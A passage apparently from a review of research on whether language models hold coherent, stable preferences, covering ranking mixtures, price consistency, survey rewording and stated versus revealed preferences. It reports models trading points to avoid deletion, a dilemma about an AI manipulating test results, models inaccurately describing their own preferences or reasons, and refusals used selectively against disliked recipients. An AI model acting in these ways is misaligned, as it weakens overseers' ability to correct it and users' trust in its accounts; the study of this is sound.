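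Three characters can each rank drinks coherently, yet their pooled answers can form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues think something similar happens inside language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

Their mixture model gives each ranking k a weight πₖ, which is the chance that it determines a given answer. Each ranking assigns item i a score θᵢₖ. The probability of picking i over j is

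P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is a Bradley–Terry probability, and αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. To summarize the weights, Chawla and colleagues calculated an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if the weights are 90% and 10%. They allowed at most five rankings.

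| Source of answers | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
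| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably on an answer.

The highest numbers of rankings are the least certain, because when Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The columns for facts are the most revealing, because a city has one population regardless of anyone's values. Yet four of the seven models seem to have two or more rankings of cities by size. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 puts it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together have 41% of the weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. Four models show the same pattern for half-lives.

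Several rankings of people in moral dilemmas could therefore reflect several moral outlooks or the same kind of confusion. We can't tell which from the effective number, but the contents of the rankings help. In the human answers, a ranking with 59% of the weight favors saving children and pregnant women, and one with 26% favors saving doctors and executives. Both are recognizable moral views. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first, with a correlation of 0.68. But one of Gemma 3's rankings favors saving a pregnant woman and sacrificing a child in a stroller, which looks more like the confusion about Denver than a moral view.

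A chooser with only one outlook can also produce cycles, as Tversky's gamblers did by ignoring small differences in the odds. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether a model has several rankings or noise affects related items together. Asking many questions in a single conversation could help distinguish the two. If a model adopts one ranking at a time, then after one answer places Denver near the top, its later answers in that conversation should do the same.

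Adding rankings improved predictions for pairs left out of the fitting, mainly for moral dilemmas and half-lives. For jokes and city populations, the gain was small or absent, even though the method found two or more rankings in several models. In those cases, the extra rankings may describe the data without helping to predict new choices.

A mixture of characters also cannot explain the failures on the ladders. If every character in a model likes each step at least as much as the one below it, every character's curve rises or stays flat, and so does their weighted average. The average can fall only if some characters rank the steps in the wrong order, or if changing the step changes which character answers. The direct comparisons make the first explanation unlikely for most models. Ajavi and colleagues nonetheless regard the low score of GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training, as strong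 support for the view that such models contain many characters. That conclusion also assumes that small changes in wording bring out different characters.

### Prices

Tests with money can measure contradictions in dollars. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions, they asked the models for the most this person would pay for a single item. In others, they listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person was indifferent between the two.

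A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each option should agree with its comparisons between options. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the listed prices are $350 and $420. The first flight leaves the person $50 better off and the second $80, so the second price could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent. If the model gives any other figure when comparing the two flights, no set of dollar values fits all its answers.

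Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested the averages, which reduces the effect of noise. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of subject and description. Five models gave significantly inconsistent answers in all nine groups. Qwen 3.6 27B did so in only four, probably because its answers varied so much that real contradictions were harder to detect. Its errors on hotels were still the largest of any model.

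Even after the researchers chose the best possible dollar value for every item, typical errors were 2–5% of the listed price for flights, 2–6% for apartments and 19–45% for hotels ($104 to $247). Direct comparisons differed significantly from the single-item estimates in 42–88% of cases, depending on the model. However, the two methods clearly favored different offers in only one to six of 48 cases per model, so the order of the offers was much more stable than the size of the differences between them.

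The experiment shows that a developer cannot treat the two questions as interchangeable. It provides less evidence about the models' values, because the models were estimating what someone else would pay. Ford and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how they are asked.

### Penalties aimed at the model

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models using outcomes that might matter to an AI system itself. The models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power or more human oversight, at a level from 0 to 10. A sixth version had no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each level.

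They looked for models that gave up points as the penalty grew, and divided the 48 combinations of model and outcome into four classes. One combination showed a smooth trade-off, four a sharp switch, 17 a weak effect and 26 no effect. They counted only the five in the first two classes, about 10%, as meaningfully coherent.

That figure makes the models look less coherent than they were. The prompt gave them the goal of maximizing points, so a model that picked 3 every time was following its instructions consistently, even though its answers revealed no concern about deletion.

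The "weak" class is also misleading because, as with the ladders, a strict rule about every step can hide a strong overall response. A model could qualify for a higher class only if its rate of picking 3 moved in one direction across all 11 levels, so a single small reversal could disqualify it. When the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities, GPT-4o's rate varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, but Mikaelson and colleagues still classified this as a weak trade-off.

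Differences between penalties are more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points at any level of deletion above zero but ignored shutdown completely. This suggests that it reacted specifically to deletion more than it showed a general concern for its survival, though a model might also reasonably see shutdown as temporary.

### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Models did best in a narrow setting where only two numbers mattered. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk (standard deviation). The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For seven open-weight models, the researchers measured the strength of each preference from the scores the model gave to the letters A and B.

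Every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity was nearly perfect for most, with scores from 0.957 to 1 for 11 models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. To describe how each model balanced return against risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, a model takes the riskier one if its β is below about 0.005. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.003, would take it, while Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.011, would not. For the open-weight models, the function explained 89–98% of the variation in the strength of preferences.

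The same models failed two other tests badly. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would choose each letter equally often and score 1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 because they almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that models choose by position when they have no other basis for choosing.

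The other failure concerned the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a rule that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. This rule is separate from the independence axiom for gambles. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, and the latter corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15.

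Such a change often has no visible effect on what a model chooses. If a model favors one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 and the odds fall to 67 to 1, it will still choose that portfolio more than 98% of the time. The failure affects choices mainly when the first two options are close. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, much as Ford and colleagues found with prices.

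A utility function for portfolios may be little evidence of a model's other preferences, since the task provides two numbers that are easy to combine. Medical decisions are a somewhat richer case. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* infers the costs that best explain models' decisions in four areas of diagnosis, and finds a fair degree of coherence in many of them. However, the models were often poor at describing the objectives their decisions implied.

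### How a good fit can hide these failures

A single utility function predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, and it could do so even if GPT-4o failed most of these stricter tests. One reason is that a single misplaced answer fails a whole curve in the ladder experiment but counts as only one error in a measure of accuracy. Each ladder has 30 curves of seven comparisons, or 210 in total. If 12 of the curves each contain one misplaced answer, only 60% of the curves pass, close to the average that Ajavi and colleagues found, yet one ranking can still account for 198 of the 210 comparisons, or 94%.

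The results also depend on which pairs are compared. A coarse ranking can predict most choices between randomly chosen outcomes, but neighboring steps of a ladder are close in value by design. If an outside statement falls between them or near both, even a slight inconsistency can reverse the order of the steps' win rates.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how strong preferences are. If the noisy ranker took tea over juice only 60% of the time, she would violate strong stochastic transitivity, but a ranking of tea, coffee and juice would still predict her usual choice in all three pairs. A model fitted to pairwise choices cannot reveal a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because such a failure can appear only when there is a third option.

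Finally, Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate utility to each outcome. If a model consistently valued intense happiness below mild happiness, the fit would predict its choices just as well. The ladders test whether the model values an outcome for the property that makes it good, which the fit cannot show.

Contradictions between options that are far apart in value would be more serious than contradictions between close ones. Ajavi and colleagues could use their existing data to find out which kind the ladders exposed. They would need to compare the size of each fall with the distance between the ladder option and the outside statement in the model's overall ranking.

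## Whether answers to value questions survive rewording

Unlike the ladder experiments, which asked the same question about different outcomes, many researchers ask about the same subject in different ways, often using questionnaires written for people. A model that values religious freedom should endorse it whether the answer options start with "agree" or "disagree". If it switches from endorsing religious freedom to rejecting it when the options are reversed, its answer depends on their order.

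### The first questionnaire studies

The Political Compass Test presents 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most earlier studies that gave the test to language models had forced them to pick one of the listed answers. When the researchers stopped forcing the models to choose, the answers changed substantively. The answers also changed with the method of forcing, when the statements were paraphrased, and when models could reply in their own words. Röttger and his colleagues favored the open format because real users seldom ask survey questions.

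Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang got a more favorable result the same year, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They measured how similar a model's answers were across paraphrases, translations, multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question, and related questions on one topic. Models were fairly consistent on all of these, though less so on contested topics such as euthanasia. The two results may be compatible, since the Political Compass Test consists largely of statements that people dispute.

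A model's overall political lean can also be more stable than its individual answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Rozado that models' political leanings stay in the same direction across different questionnaires. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning answer to each of 62 statements 65% of the time, independently. Two runs will agree on any one statement only about 55% of the time, but about 99% of runs will contain more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The model has a consistent bias that predicts its overall lean well but its answer to any particular statement poorly.

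### Format changes and national differences

Researchers who study whether models share the values of particular cultures usually assume that a model's answers are stable when only the format changes, that its agreement with a culture on a few issues extends to others, and that a prompt can make it answer as people from a given country would. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

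To test stability, the researchers took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four answers running from one extreme to the other. They reversed the order of the answers, and separately asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. When answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation among 15 countries, which was 0.114. Each step on a four-point scale is worth a third, so a model would shift by about 0.114 if it moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

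Choosing by position could explain part of this. A model that always picks the first answer would call religion "very important" in one order and "not at all important" when the order is reversed, the largest possible shift. But choosing by position doesn't explain the shifts between numbers and text, where the order stayed the same.

The comparison with countries is also a little unfair, because it compares the effect of format on models with the effect of nationality on people. Format affects people's survey answers too, and Khan and colleagues did not give people the altered questionnaires. Their result is still a serious problem for claims about which country a model resembles, since the answer could depend on how the experimenter numbered the options.

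They also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then judged the letters while the researchers varied the procedure.

| What changed | Smallest and largest effect | Dimensions with a significant effect (p < 0.01) |
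|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Using a 4-, 5- or 6-point scale | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Judging as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The effects are not strictly comparable between rows, because Khan and colleagues used a difference between averages for changes with two versions and a standard deviation for changes with three. Still, the number of points on the scale, which has nothing to do with the merits of a letter, made little difference, while the role made much more. The change of role may have been less trivial than they intended, because only the hiring manager's prompt described "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A manager at such an organization might reasonably favor applicants with a long-term outlook,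 and the role had its largest effect on that dimension.

### Extending and steering a model's answers

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation with a 24-question survey that scores respondents on six cultural dimensions. The models answered it as if they were people from 65 countries. The researchers clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then using every smaller subset of them, and measured how well the groupings agreed. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance.

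However, it was also close to chance in the human data. A country's individualism is a poor predictor of its attitude toward uncertainty, and nobody concludes from this that its people have no values. The result is a good reason not to judge a model's whole outlook from a handful of questions, but it doesn't show that models differ from people. It also provides little evidence about the default persona, because the models were imitating various countries.

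To test steering, the researchers asked models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. They then divided the average distance between models' and countries' answers by the average distance between one country's answers and another's. The ratio was 6.14 with a simple instruction and 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimized using real survey answers. Even with the optimized prompt, another country's answers would on average have been a better guide to a nation's opinions than those of a model trying to imitate it.

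Some of this distance may come from comparing single answers with averages. Suppose half of a country's respondents choose the second of four answers and half choose the third. Their average falls midway between the two, so every respondent is about 0.17 away from it, which is more than the standard deviation between countries. By this measure, even ordinary citizens would seem to represent their own country poorly. The ratio for individual people would therefore be a useful comparison.

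### When "no preference" is an option

Khan and colleagues also tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o whether it would save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle answer, it favored some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that every time.

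They conclude that the apparent ranking was largely a product of the forced format. This is plausible, and we would expect it if GPT-4o were nearly indifferent and had only slight preferences that decided its answer when it had to choose. But the 100% rate of middle answers is suspicious. Post-training encourages a model to say that all lives are equal, and a model that had learned to say so would choose the middle answer whether or not nationality affected its other decisions.

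Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, whereas the exchange rates came from comparing different numbers of people. It would help to repeat their experiment with unequal numbers, such as one person from Japan and two from the United States, while keeping the "No preference" option. A model that values the lives equally should then save the two Americans. If it still answers "No preference", it is either avoiding the comparison or ignoring the numbers, and its "No preference" answers in the one-to-one comparisons were not good evidence of equal concern.

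### Moral dilemmas from different angles

Questionnaires mostly ask for ratings, but a model's moral reasoning can also contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four dilemmas and asked about each in nine ways. Three versions stressed duties (deontology), three stressed consequences (utilitarianism) and three stressed character (virtue ethics). They gave the 36 prompts to three small open-weight models, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then used Gemini to help translate the replies into formal logic, and looked for contradictions between replies to the same dilemma within the same ethical school.

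The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, represents seven of nine pairs of replies. It comes from the versions of one dilemma that stressed duty, in which the model must decide whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. Across all the dilemmas and schools of ethics, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18%. In four of the 12 combinations of dilemma and school, no model contradicted itself.

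Even some of the 19 are doubtful. One prompt about the dying woman called the lie a violation of "the universal duty to always tell the truth" and asked whether this was morally correct. Another described telling her the truth as "rigid adherence to a rule" and asked whether *that* was morally correct. Llama replied to both that a comforting lie might be justified and that the matter was complex. Nokhiz and colleagues counted the pair as inconsistent because one reply made the answer depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would think the two replies came from the same person. Each prompt also got only one reply, so we can't tell how often a model would contradict itself if asked the identical question twice.

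### When a rewording changes the question

The dementia prompts illustrate a common reply to all these studies, that rewording a question often turns it into a different question. Lying and telling the truth are different acts, so answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other isn't a contradiction. Mazeika made the same reply when his critic spelled out who would die. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that we shouldn't dismiss a model's response to framing as mere fluctuation.

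A different answer sometimes reflects a change in circumstances rather than inconsistent values. If we tell someone that she has just lost her job and then ask how important money is, she may rate it higher than she did last week, even if her values haven't changed. But this can't explain every reversal. If an answer about the importance of religion changes when "very important" moves from the top of the list of options to the bottom, the new order hasn't provided a reason to answer differently.

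If we use this reply too freely and treat every wording as a separate question, a ranking measured with one wording applies only to that wording. It cannot help anyone predict what the model will do when a user phrases things differently. Similarly, redescribing the circular chooser's drinks removed her contradictions, but it also meant that her preferences in one situation could not help predict her choices in another.

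Researchers could ask people beforehand which versions of a question are equivalent. If most people think two versions ask the same thing, and give the same answers to both, then a model that answers them differently is inconsistent in a way that people aren't. If people's answers also shift, the model's shift is harder to interpret, because the versions may differ in meaning or people may be subject to the same framing effect.

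### Writing a case and then judging it

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, had a model write its own test cases instead of using paraphrases. They asked it to write short exchanges in which an assistant either complied with a value principle, such as one about physical safety, or violated it. The same model then judged each exchange in a new conversation, with no sign of who had written it. A model that applies the principle consistently should recognize the violations it was asked to write.

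This test covered 24 models, with 158 principles and about 100 exchanges for each. The share of cases in which a model's judgment matched its earlier intention ranged from 71.04% for Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct to 99.80% for GPT-5.1. For some models, the share varied with language. DeepSeek-R1 matched its own intentions in 98.5% of cases in Chinese and 93.1% in English. This variation is weak evidence of the values those models express in real conversations.

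High agreement can be misleading, a problem Wu and colleagues call "deceptive consistency". They asked for roughly equal numbers of compliant and violating exchanges, but some models wrote very few violations. Such a model can score well by calling everything compliant. The researchers therefore also calculated a balanced score, which gives the two kinds of exchange equal weight. The last column below is the raw score a judge would get by answering "compliant" every time.

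| Model | Share of violating cases | Raw agreement | Balanced agreement | Raw agreement if always "compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 39.1% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.2% | 93.5% | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7% | 90.2% | 50.9% | 90.3% |

Qwen3-14B was highly consistent overall, but its raw and balanced scores together imply that it agreed with itself on about 99% of the compliant exchanges and only 36% of the violating ones. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than a judge who never read the exchanges.

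Low agreement can also mislead. Wu and colleagues had 200 disagreements audited blind, and 82% arose because the model had failed to write the kind of exchange it was asked for. Only 15% arose because the model misjudged an exchange that was written as intended. The instructions partly explain this, because the model was asked to write violations but forbidden to include illegal content, violence, hate speech or invasions of privacy. A principle of physical safety is hard to violate under those rules, and a model that wrote something harmless and later called it harmless was judging correctly.

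Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct seems to have had this trouble. It came last in the test of self-agreement but reached 94% accuracy on 710 difficult exchanges on which three other models had agreed on the verdict. If the audit's proportions hold for this model, it truly reversed its judgment in only about 4% of its own cases. The headline figure of 71% measures how reliably a developer can use the model to write and label its own training examples, and is much weaker evidence of whether the model applies one standard to itself and another to its judgments.

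### Swings between runs

A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues call this "swing" and contrast it with "rigidity", a model's tendency to return to the same positions despite attempts to correct it. They try to explain how both could occur in one system.

Their evidence that answers vary comes from emoji prediction rather than value questions. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each to predict the emoji that belonged to a tweet, at a temperature of 0.2. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same, while answers to mathematics problems hardly varied. Choosing an emoji is in some sense a matter of taste, but a model whose emoji choices vary could still answer questions about cruelty consistently.

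A changed answer doesn't mean that a model has no preference. A model that chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time would choose tea in all of five runs only about a third of the time. Repeated runs are more informative when experimenters also vary the wording. If a model picks an answer 80% of the time under one wording and 30% under another that means the same, random variation around a single rate can't fully explain the difference.

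Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 situations that combined different levels of economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. They converted the answers into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, security and benevolence, and compared these scores with those of about 95,000 people.

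The models' scores formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across situations than people did within any national group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic value system with a concentrated core.

The comparison of spread doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The human figures measure how much people differ from one another, whereas each model's figure measures how much one model's own answers vary. We would expect one person answering the survey in 625 imagined situations to vary less than a whole country does, and we would expect the same of a program that had only fixed habits.

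One such habit, choosing the most emphatic answer, could also put a model at the edge of the human range. A model that tends to call friends, work and religion all "very important" would score high on many values at once and vary little between situations. The human group that most resembled the leading models scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction together, and this habit would explain that pattern about as well as a distinctive outlook would. Reversing the answer scales, as Khan and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

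The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Five language models labeled each question with the Schwartz values it measured, and all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's theory has a separate value, benevolence, for concern for the welfare of people close to oneself.

A better sign of structure is that the situations easily shifted the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism but barely moved those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). If the models were just sensitive to any change in the prompt, we would expect the effects to be more even. The steady scores could reflect robust values, or they could reflect that developers train models hardest to be kind and fair to everyone. In that case, a model may have learned what to say about benevolence more thoroughly than it has learned to be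 benevolent.

### Why language models love octopuses

A model can give a very stable answer that doesn't reflect a value. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name their favorite animal, ten times each in new conversations. They chose the octopus in 37 of 40 answers, and Gemini chose the dolphin in the other three. Sean Harrington tested 22 models and also found that the octopus was the most common answer, but it made up only 37% of the total.

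This preference is impressively stable when the same question is repeated. But when Schwitzgebel started new conversations by asking for the models' *second* favorite animal, they said "octopus" in 11 of 12 cases. When he then asked for their favorite, they usually named a crow, a raven or the crow family.

A single ranking of animals can't put the octopus both first and second. Nearly all the answers fit a simpler rule, which is that the model names the octopus first when someone asks what animals it likes. This rule resembles the position picker's because it ties the answer to a place in the conversation. Schwitzgebel found similar results when he asked ChatGPT and Grok about ice cream. They tended to name mint chocolate chip first, whichever question he started with.

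He was more interested in whether the models could predict their own answers than in whether they really had favorites. In the ten conversations where a model had named the octopus second and something else first, he asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had started by asking for its favorite. Every model said no or probably not. He then asked how often it would name the octopus as its favorite. ChatGPT and Grok said never or almost never, Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini said 0% in one conversation and 30% in another. In his first test, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had named the octopus as their favorite 100% of the time, and Gemini had done so 70% of the time.

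One might defend the models with Chalmers's view that we talk to an entity tied to a single conversation. On this view, asking about a second favorite may create an entity that really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that such an entity should have said that a different opening question would have produced a different entity, which liked octopuses best. Instead, Grok insisted that crows had long been its favorite.

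This failure makes it risky to trust a model's own account of whether its answers reflect a lasting value. Grok's description of its preferences fitted the conversation so far but no other conversation. A model that sounds just as confident and sincere when it explains its verdict on euthanasia or inequality may be making the same mistake.

The octopus answer is weak evidence of a preference because it seems to come up only when a model is asked for its favorite animal. Someone who loved octopuses would also tend to choose a documentary about octopuses over one about crows, and might hesitate to order octopus in a restaurant. A researcher could offer a model such choices without mentioning favorites, varying which animal comes first. If the model still favored the octopus, that would be some reason to think it prefers octopuses. But if it chose the octopus only when asked for a favorite,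 giving that answer 37 times out of 40 would show how firmly it had learned a reply.

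## Whether measured preferences predict what models do

When a model names the octopus as its favorite animal, it gives what economists call a *stated preference*, a claim about what it prefers in the abstract. If it chose a documentary about octopuses over one about crows, it would show a *revealed preference*, one implied by a choice in a concrete situation. The distinction is less clear for a language model than for a person, because a model's choices are usually text too. Researchers have nonetheless compared models' preferences with their choices in imagined dilemmas, their advice, their refusals and the quality of their work. The preferences predict some of these far better than others.

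### Choices in imagined dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They got a stated ranking by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for every pair and in five wordings. They got a revealed ranking by having the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labeled the values behind each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the alternative.

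The models' stated rankings of 16 values did not help predict their choices. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking based on choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. The minus signs mean little, since two unrelated rankings of 16 values would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's about 23% of the time.

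The choices were much more consistent than chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude's revealed rankings scored 0.762 across five settings, while its stated rankings scored 0.550 across the five wordings. GPT-4o scored 0.692 for revealed rankings and 0.629 for stated ones. In most model families, neither a larger model nor longer reasoning changed the revealed ranking much.

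It is less certain that this stable pattern is a ranking of values. If privacy usually supports the action that follows the rules, and a model nearly always follows the rules, privacy would rank first even if it had no influence on the model's choices. Chiu and colleagues had people review 150 of the dilemmas. The reviewers mostly agreed that the labeled values supported the actions, but their agreement doesn't show that those values influenced the model's choices.

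Chiu and colleagues report that the revealed rankings are related to behavior outside the dilemmas, specifically risky behavior on HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Because this finding compares models with each other, it could help a developer guess which of 20 models is riskiest, but it doesn't show that one model's ranking predicts what that model will do from case to case.

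*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete situations on 23 topics. The rate at which GPT-4.1 followed a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points when a concrete situation replaced the general question. The average change for Gemini 2.0 Flash was about 36 points.

Some of these changes are consistent with the principles the models endorsed. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians. It stayed on course when swerving would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the model's principle, but the model had endorsed only a trade of one life for five.

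When GPT-4.1 chose a partner as "Peter", it picked the more attractive candidate. When it chose as "Kate", who had the same looks and income as Peter, it picked the higher earner. It explained the second choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed. The model may have been predicting what a typical woman would choose, but then its explanation should have mentioned gender.

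### Allowing a neutral answer

Forced questions can exaggerate the gap between stated and revealed preferences, because the resulting ranking rests partly on comparisons where the model has no firm preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84% of Gu and colleagues' general questions despite instructions to pick an answer, so Gu and colleagues left the model out of their comparison.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues repeated Chiu and colleagues' experiment on 24 models but let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", at first only to the abstract questions. A ranking of values based on the remaining answers matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas much better than a ranking based on forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Every model was neutral on at least 48% of the abstract questions, so the remaining answers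 probably reflected its firmest views. More capable models also had higher correlations in this version, but not when the abstract questions forced a choice.

When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to around zero or below. The models may still have had preferences that the rankings failed to capture. If a model answers neutrally in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 decisions remain for ranking 16 values, and a few odd answers could reorder the whole list.

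Which version matters depends on how people use the model. A chatbot can tell a user that the answer depends on the circumstances, but an agent that finds fraud in a company's accounts must either report it or not. Forced choices are closer to the agent's situation, and in them a model's firm stated priorities help predict what it will choose.

The stated ranking does not seem to be a rule that the model applies when it chooses. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas, which should have made its choices match the ranking more closely. The match improved slightly for a few models, but many, including the Claude models, moved further from their stated priorities.

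### Advice and refusals

Advice can change what a user does, unlike a model's answer to a dilemma about a fictional AI system. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the preferences of five leading models, which they did not name, among 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the same models which of two recipients a user should donate to, and how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients. These questions did not mention the model's own preferences.

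All five models recommended what they preferred, with a correlation between preferences and advice of 0.94 to 0.98 for choices between two recipients and 0.80 to 0.91 for dividing money. Two methods of measuring the preferences themselves, paired choices and a direct ranking of 36 recipients, correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. Preferences therefore predicted paired advice at least as well as one measure of preferences predicted the other, although the numbers of recipients differed.

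Such a close match suggests that "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question for a model. The prompt made them more alike by acknowledging that the decision was subjective, which may have made the model more likely to give its own view. The finding still matters in practice because someone who asks for advice on giving will get an answer shaped by a ranking that may be unknown to both the user and the developer.

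The preferences also correlated with refusals, which are less like the original question. When Slama and colleagues removed an instruction that had discouraged refusals, the models often declined to give advice. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer to each question. All five models refused more often when a comparison involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

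The models' reasons for refusing also changed with the recipient. In three of the models, 96–99% of refusals involving the most-liked quarter of recipients described the choice as personal. For the least-liked quarter, only 51–61% did, and refusals more often cited a need to stay neutral. An appeal to neutrality was therefore a sign that the model disliked the recipient.

### Accuracy on questions and longer tasks

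Slama and colleagues then tested whether models answer more accurately when a recipient they prefer would benefit. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be less accurate for preferred recipients, and two showed no clear relationship.

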